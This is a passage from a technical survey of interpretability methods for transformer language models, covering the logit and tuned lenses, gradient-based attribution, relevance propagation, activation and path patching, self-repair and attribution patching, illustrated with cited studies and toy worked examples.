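Instead of splitting the final residual stream, one can ask what the model would predict if it stopped early. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer:

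$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Applying the lens after a given layer is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. Apart from differences in the normalisation scale, the change in the lens's logit difference across a layer equals that layer's direct attribution. In the toy model, the lens gives a logit difference of 0.3 after layer 1 and 2.3 after layer 2.

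On GPT-2, the logit lens's predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works much less well on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. Even when its predictions at intermediate layers were averaged over many texts, they gave some words too much probability. This bias was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared in the paper (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

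The logit lens can be misleading at early layers, partly because later layers may add a similar vector to every text, which the lens leaves out. The directions a model uses to represent something can also change from layer to layer. Suppose an early layer stores the choice between London and Paris along the first axis of a plane, the unembedding uses only the second axis, and a later layer rotates the first axis onto the second. The early layer then contains the information needed to choose, but the logit lens gives a difference of zero between the two cities' logits. A difference of zero at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

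The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix can undo a rotation, and the vector can supply what later layers usually add. Training adjusts both so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer of the models tested.

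The correction creates a new ambiguity. In the toy model, the residual stream after layer 1 contains the flag, which fully determines what layer 2 will add. A tuned lens can learn to turn the flag into 2 points of score, so after layer 1 it would already give 2.3, and layer 2 would seem to contribute nothing. The logit lens would give 0.3. Both values are right, because the logit lens measures what the layers so far have written towards the output, while the tuned lens measures how well a simple formula can predict the output from the current state.

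A trained lens might also pick up information that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most affected the tuned lens, then removed them from the model's residual stream one at a time. The directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to have the most influence on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). On Pythia 160M, they also replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from other texts. The changes in the lens's predictions matched the changes in the model's output better at later layers than at early ones, so early readings call for more caution even with a tuned lens.

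The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens may not extend to every kind of token. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses on language models that receive images as a series of visual tokens, and measured how many of these tokens each lens made interpretable. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of language model and image encoder, and did worse in the other three. Its training followed the original recipe but used only visual positions. One possible reason is that the tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final predictions at those positions, which may not describe the image.

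### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Direct attribution and the logit lens both skip the later layers. Gradients go through them. Multiplying the gradient of the score *S* with respect to an activation $h_i$ by the activation itself gives a rough estimate of how much the activation contributes:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{activation} = h_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_i}$$

In the toy model, layer 1 writes 0.3 directly into the score and also writes a flag of 1. The score's gradient is 1 for the direct contribution and 2 for the flag. Layer 1's attribution is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.3, which now includes its effect through layer 2. Layer 2 still gets 2.0. The two attributions add up to 4.3, nearly twice the actual score, because the 2 points that depend on both layers are counted twice. Attributions of this kind shouldn't be added across layers that feed into one another.

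A gradient describes only the model's behaviour close to the current activation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses two ways this can mislead. If the score is the smaller of the activation *y* and 1, and *y* is 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though setting *y* to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. If the score instead stays at zero until *y* reaches 1 and then rises one for one with *y*, an activation of 1.1 produces a score of 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1.

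Integrated gradients avoid both errors. The method starts from a baseline activation $h'$ that represents the absence of whatever one wants to explain, moves in a straight line to the actual activation *h*, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i-h_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the two examples now get the correct values of 1 and 0.1. More generally, the attributions of all activations in the layer add up to the change in the score:

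$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S(h)-S(h')$$

This property is called completeness. When integrated gradients is applied to the whole residual stream, at all positions, between a run on a baseline prompt and a run on the prompt of interest, the attributions at layer 3 add up to the difference between the two scores, and so do those at layer 20. These totals therefore can't show which layer matters most, though the method can still divide the credit among the positions or units within a layer.

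Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, uses a different path. It moves the model's input *x* in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ and lets the hidden layer follow. For a neuron *y* in that layer,

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where the derivatives are those at the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals integrated gradients along the curved path that the hidden layer takes. In practice, one can run the model on *n* evenly spaced inputs between $x'$ and *x*, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in *y* since the step before, and add up the results. Conductance is also complete within each layer.

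The path can change how the score is divided. Suppose the score for "London" is the product of two units' activations, one unit active when the prompt names Big Ben and the other when it asks for a location. Both activations go from 0 to 1. If they move in a straight line, each unit gets 0.5. But if the input moves in a straight line and the location unit lags, rising as $\alpha^2$ while the name unit rises as $\alpha$, conductance gives 1/3 to the name unit and 2/3 to the location unit.

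The baseline can make an even bigger difference. In the same example, straight-line integrated gradients give:

| Baseline | Name unit | Location unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Another landmark, same question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Big Ben, a different question | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. With another landmark as the baseline, the attribution explains why the model answers "London" for Big Ben in particular, which is what someone planning to change that fact would want to know. An all-zero embedding is a common default for text, but it has no such clear meaning. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because users normally have no correct answer to guide their choice of baseline.

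The evidence that these refinements are worth the extra computation is mixed. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the attribution of single filters in an image classifier with the drop in the score after removing them. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. When they used each method to choose five filters for a new classifier, its accuracy was 69% with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points.

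Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' attributions. Integrated gradients were no more accurate than multiplying a single gradient by the neuron's difference from its baseline, and took 564 seconds instead of 14. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against relying on the single gradient, because it is vulnerable to saturation in other models.

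### Randomisation tests

A plausible heat map may have little to do with what the model has learned, whatever method produced it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a new model on the same data with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay the same cannot help explain what the model learned from training.

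In tests on image classifiers, plain gradients changed, as they should, when the weights were randomized. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient times input by randomising a model's weights, starting with the top layers. In maps of absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input (or its difference from the baseline), so the image remains visible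 whatever the gradients are. In a language model, a few entries of the residual stream are much larger than the rest and could show up in the attribution in the same way. It is therefore sensible to keep the signs in a layer attribution and to compare it with one from a copy of the model with random weights.

Later studies made the results for particular methods less certain. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights when tested on images, as in the original tests. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The tests can reveal that a method ignores the model in a given setting, but passing them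 does not prove that the method's attributions are correct.

### The impossibility theorem

A more general objection concerns completeness itself. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a feature's attribution reveals how the output would respond if someone changed that feature a little. Their theorem has three main premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, satisfy both conditions.
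- The baseline includes values outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class that contains enough functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. Under the theorem, no rule for doing this is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, a rule guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of the models in which the output rises may also misclassify 80% or more of the models in which it falls.

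A single feature that goes from a baseline of 0 to an actual value of 1 shows why. Completeness requires its attribution to equal the total change in the output. Three models could all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. The first model's output rises steadily, the second's reaches 1 halfway and stays there, and the third's overshoots 1 and is falling at the actual value. The feature gets an attribution of 1 in all three, but increasing it slightly further would raise the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can also construct a model with many features that has any chosen attribution for a feature and any chosen behaviour near the actual input.

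A worst-case result might matter little for the models that training actually produces, so they also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In nearly all experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at telling whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

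The theorem also applies to interventions, because the layers above an intervention point are themselves a neural network that takes activations as input. A large positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that steering further in the same direction will raise the score. Completeness still correctly accounts for the difference between the score and the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear, as the last step of direct logit attribution is once the scale is fixed. Plain gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes.

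For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model, many times if necessary. In one example with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to find more than 90% of the cases where the output is sensitive to a feature, with no false alarms.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same. If an input $z_i$ reaches a unit $z_j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, it receives a share of that unit's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to its contribution:

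$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with value 2 and relevance 4, the inputs receive relevance of about 6 and −2. Relevance passes unchanged through the nonlinear function of an MLP block. In the toy model, the 2 points from layer 2 flow back to the copy of the flag, so layer 1 receives 2.3 in total, as it does with gradients.

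Attention is harder because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prompt, the attention weights and the vectors it copies. Early versions of LRP for transformers treat the weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the copied vectors. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives half to each. If a head's weighted copy of "Ben" has a relevance of 1.4, 0.7 goes to the copied vector and 0.7 to the attention weight. AttnLRP passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. It can therefore assign relevance to a word that made the head attend to "Ben", even if the head copied nothing from that word. The softmax step does not preserve the total relevance exactly, because softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

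Arras and colleagues show that both versions amount to gradient times input with modified gradients, which makes them fast to compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to explain forecasting models in a single backward pass. LRP gets this speed by making simplifying assumptions. In addition to its rules for attention, it treats the normalisation scale as a constant, as direct logit attribution does.

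ALTI-Logit extends direct logit attribution back to the input tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) first calculates how many logits each attention block adds by reading from each position. It then estimates how much of each input token is present at that position, using a refined form of attention rollout that compares the vectors a position receives with the vector that results. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time", and the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. ALTI-Logit reports the contributions of MLP blocks separately for each layer, without tracing them back to the input.

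In "A report about the Impressionists has", ALTI-Logit attributed GPT-2 Small's preference for "has" over "have" mainly to "report", the word that determines the verb form. Two gradient methods and a method that deletes words did not. Across several sets of grammatical tests, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without rollout ranked the relevant words higher than these alternatives did. The full version did better when the relevant word was far from the prediction. These tests assume that the model uses the grammatically relevant word, so a method could score poorly for correctly showing that the model relies on something else.

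ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP had each ranked first in earlier evaluations, but none of those evaluations compared ALTI-Logit with LRP. Arras and colleagues built a test to compare them, using real sentences with the subject of each verb marked. They applied it to BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the subject. Like the earlier grammatical tests, it evaluates attributions to words, so a method that identifies the right word could still divide the credit among the layers incorrectly.

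*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source program that combines several kinds of attribution on one screen. It draws the model as a graph, with a column for each token and two points per layer, and shows only the attention links and MLP blocks whose importance to a chosen prediction exceeds an adjustable threshold. Clicking a link shows which head is mainly responsible, along with its attention map and a contribution map. Each row of the contribution map adds up to the head's importance rather than to one, so a head that contributes almost nothing looks pale even if it places all its weight on one token. Clicking an MLP block lists the neurons that contributed most, and clicking a point shows the logit lens for that position and the words that the last block promoted or suppressed.

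The program works with models of up to 30 billion parameters. According to Tufanov and colleagues, its method is about 100 times faster than typical activation patching. It is faster because it calculates all importances from a single run, without changing activations to see whether the prediction changes.

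## Measuring a layer's effect by swapping activations

Activation patching tests a component by changing its output and running the rest of the model again. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for people outside the field, describes the experiment as three runs:

1. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean run) and save its activations.
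2. Run it on the second prompt (the corrupted run) and record the output.
3. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with the saved one. All later layers then compute their outputs from the changed state.

The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. If the third run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually rescale the movement:

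$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *S* is the score, here the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit. If *S* is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the activation recovers 3/5, or 60%, of the difference. Repeating the third run for every layer and position fills in a layer-by-token heat map.

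In the toy model from the previous section, suppose the clean run has the flag *a* = 1 and a score of 2.3, and the corrupted run has *a* = 0 and a score of 0. Restoring layer 1's output in the corrupted run also restores the flag that layer 2 reads, so the score returns to 2.3, a recovery of 100%. Restoring only layer 2's output gives 2.0, or 87%. Like the gradient attributions in that section, these total effects overlap and add up to more than the score, so they aren't shares of it.

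### Restoring and corrupting

One can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring (or denoising) tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting (or noising) tests whether the activation is necessary for it.

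In the toy model, both directions give the same numbers because the layers simply add things up. Suppose instead that a later component combines the outputs of two heads, A and B, each of which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

| How the score depends on A and B | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It is 1 only if both are 1 | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
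| It is 1 if either is 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |

Restoring one component at a time misses heads that only work together, while corrupting one at a time misses heads that can replace each other. It is therefore worth running both kinds of experiment when the structure is unknown.

Restoring a late component can also restore the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", because the model computed that activation from the head's clean output. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either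 word in a clean run would remove "Prize", which shows that all four are necessary.

### How the set-up affects the result

Patching can only locate components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with alternatives to "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that process the language. Neither would find a component that only detects that the sentence states a fact. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploring and a wide variety of prompts for confirming a result.

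Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead, usually by adding it to the embeddings of the landmark's name. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared this method with replacing the subject with a similar one. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished when they replaced the subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

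Part of the reason may be that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in normal use. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in how GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the answer, "Mary", to a set of attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, "S-inhibition" heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" attend from the last position to the other name and copy it.

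On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping one name for another preserved this behaviour but reversed the names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 49% of the logit difference with noise, compared with 104% when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss all results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. They recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable counterpart exists.

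The choice of names to replace also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching single heads detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three.

Scoring patches by probability can also hide heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two such heads, called negative name movers. In the corrupted runs with replaced names, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 0.027. One of the negative heads lowered the probability by only 0.022 and went undetected. Both were detected with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

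The score can also come from inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, for example, using a name mover head's attention to the correct name. Patching earlier components then shows which of them control that cell of the attention map.

Researchers also often restore several adjacent layers at once, which tends to exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the results. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Restoring a window keeps corrupted information from entering between its layers, and the layers may do something together that none can do alone. The result therefore describes the whole window, so patching single layers is a better starting point for editing a single layer.

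### From single connections to circuits

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it can't show which later components pass the effect on. Path patching tests one connection at a time. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as an extension of activation patching to the edges of the model's computational graph. When path patching is used to restore clean behavior, the researcher feeds a sender's clean output to only one receiver, while the receiver's other inputs keep their corrupted values. The receiver's new output then goes into the corrupted run, and the layers after it recompute as usual.

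In the toy model, restoring only the direct path from layer 1 to the score gives layer 1's direct effect, 0.3. Restoring only the path from layer 1 to layer 2 gives its indirect effect, 2.0. These add up to its total effect of 2.3.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of heads that patching whole components can't distinguish. In the first, head A affects the output solely through head B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Only path patching can tell them apart, by testing the direct path from A to the output, which exists only in the second. The difference matters to someone who plans to silence B, because this would block A's influence completely in the first arrangement but only adjust it in the second.

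Researchers typically assemble a circuit in the coarse-to-fine order described earlier and finish by testing the connections between the components that mattered. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the connection that carries "Nobel" to the head and the one that carries "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". Preserving the answer while corrupting everything else also requires leaving the connection from the head to the neuron clean. Patching heads one by one was not enough to find the full name circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Zhang and Nanda concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection were both necessary.

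Once they have a candidate circuit *C*, researchers can corrupt every component outside it and let the components inside it compute normally. Faithfulness is the share of the effect that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{S_{C}-S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $S_C$ is the score with only the circuit left clean. If someone claims that layer 2 alone is the circuit in the toy model, the test gives 0, because a corrupted layer 1 no longer supplies the flag. Yet restoring layer 2's output had recovered 87% of the score. Layer 1 alone has a faithfulness of 0.3/2.3, or 13%, and the two layers together have 100%.

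High faithfulness doesn't prove that a circuit is small or complete. The whole model always reaches 100%, so Heimersheim and Nanda also consider a circuit's size. They are more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%. Faithfulness is harder to interpret when some components lower the score. If two heads each add 3 to the score and a third subtracts 3, the full model scores 3. A circuit containing just one of the positive heads also scores 3 and is "100% faithful", although it leaves out the other two heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the circuit's full distribution of predictions with the original model's helps in part, because it penalises deviations in both directions, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

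### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that components often matter even when removing them barely changes the output. The study used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer's attention block and MLP block, it compared the block's direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the effect of replacing the block's output with its output on other prompts.

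For most prompts and layers, removing a block lowered the answer's logit by less than the block's direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt later layers that depend on the block. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made layer 20's attention block contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP blocks normally lowered the preferred answer's logit, but they lowered it less when the attention block that had promoted the answer was removed. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention block that directly adds 1 to the logit would then appear to add only 0.3 in an ablation test.

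Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup components to the heads in the second row of the table above, where either head is enough on its own. Corrupting one of those heads hides its role, but a backup is usually imperfect, so the original component's role tends to remain visible. An earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

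In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same behaviour in single heads on general text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens, along with models from other families, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. But its size varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head.

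Some of the repair needs no backup head at all. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller scale (σ′ instead of σ) and enlarges all the remaining contributions. For a head in a last layer with nothing after it except the normalisation,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

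where DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair arises in this way. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on all of them when they set the head's output to zero, but on 91% when they used its output from other text, so zeroing a component can itself distort the measurement.

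Later layers also counteract earlier ones when no layer has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the next layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one added. On average, layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In causal tests, the strength of the correction depended on what the previous layer had added. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction that follows it, which is another reason the layer's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect.

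A small ablation effect can be hard to interpret. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the five attention heads that contributed most at any one layer after the intervention changed the detection rate by less than 3%. They consider this consistent with self-repair, but it would also happen if many heads each contributed a little and none compensated for the others.

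Fonseca Rivera and Africa also held the outputs of entire attention blocks at their values from a run without steering. With a vector for "anger", freezing the blocks in layers 29 and 30 lowered the probability of a report from 0.72 to 0.54. Freezing those in all layers from 29 to 41 lowered it to 0.39, close to the 0.35 without steering. Attention was important for detection, even though no group of five heads in one layer was. When single ablations have little effect, it makes sense to ablate larger groups, or to compare each component's direct effect with its total effect, before ruling out a layer.

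### Patching one direction within a layer

A layer's state contains much more than the concept under study, so researchers often try to patch only the part that represents the concept. In the simplest case, this part is a single direction *v* of length one. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the states on two prompts, patching from A into B along *v* gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}}=h_B+\big(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

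Distributed alignment search (DAS), a widely used method, uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the desired output when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the concept.

We can see why with a state of two numbers. Let $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (0, 0)$, and suppose the rest of the model uses only the second number. The first number differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. The second could affect the output but is the same for both prompts, so they call its direction dormant. Copying the whole state from A to B doesn't change the output. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because the second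 number now has a value it didn't have on either prompt.

Makelov and colleagues expect this illusion to be common in the neurons of MLP blocks. An MLP block usually has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neuron activity leave its output unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, DAS found a direction in an MLP block that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the "John and Mary" task, although the block contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction that they could confirm was the model's own representation of the same information. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

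Wu and colleagues have disputed this interpretation in a reply. The dispute may depend partly on whether the dormant direction is part of the model's computation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same patch can be described another way, in which a block contains two directions that both carry the concept and normally cancel. Patching one of them would then expose a real part of the computation. They find this implausible as a general account because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

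Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't depend on settling the matter. They compare the learned patch with copying the whole state at the same place. Copying involves no learning, so it measures what the model itself passes on there. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output.

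Suppose the state changes by (1, 0) between the prompts and the score is the sum of its two numbers. Copying the whole state raises the score by 1. The best single direction lies halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and patching along it changes the state by about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the score by 1.207. The part left out is (0.146, −0.354), with an effect of −0.207. The learned direction does better only because it moves the second number, which was the same on both prompts. If all pairs of prompts share one direction that the output reads, and θ is the angle between it and the average change in the state, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

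$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{effect of the whole state}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the final state before the output. At that angle, one direction can produce about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability of the desired answer, which pushes DAS towards such directions. Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole final state in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, often two or three times as large. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same initial directions but trained them to match the effect of copying the whole state, the resulting effects differed from it by a median of 3%. The excess came mainly from the training objective, so a larger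 effect is not evidence that DAS has isolated the concept more cleanly.

In six smaller models, patching the direction learned by DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for instance, copying the verb's whole state at layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the difference between a positive and a negative review, whereas patching only the learned direction moved it by 86%. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full difference.

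Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make the last position attend more to the patched word, even where copying the whole state would leave that attention low. Fixing all later attention weights at their unpatched values removed 58% of the excess across the six models but preserved 90% of the effect of copying whole states.

An inflated patch still changes the model's behaviour, so the same direction may be useful for steering. But the patch is poor evidence of where the model processes the concept unless the researcher also reports the effect of copying the whole state at the same layer and position.

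## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Activation patching takes a separate run for every activation it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model, which is too many to test individually. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses gradients to estimate all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Some of the estimates are badly wrong, and most later work on the method tries to predict which ones or to correct them with little extra compute.

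### The straight-line estimate

Let *M*(*a*) be the score as a function of one component's activation *a*, with everything else about the prompt held fixed, and let *δ* be the difference between that component's activation on the other prompt and *a*. Activation patching measures *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*). Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx \nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

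A forward pass on each prompt gives *δ* for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The formula is gradient times activation, with the activation replaced by its difference between the two prompts. The gradient comes from the run being patched, which is the clean run when estimating the effect of corrupting it and the corrupted run when estimating the effect of restoring it. The toy model in the earlier sections is linear, so its estimates (2.3 for layer 1 and 2.0 for layer 2) equal the exact effects.

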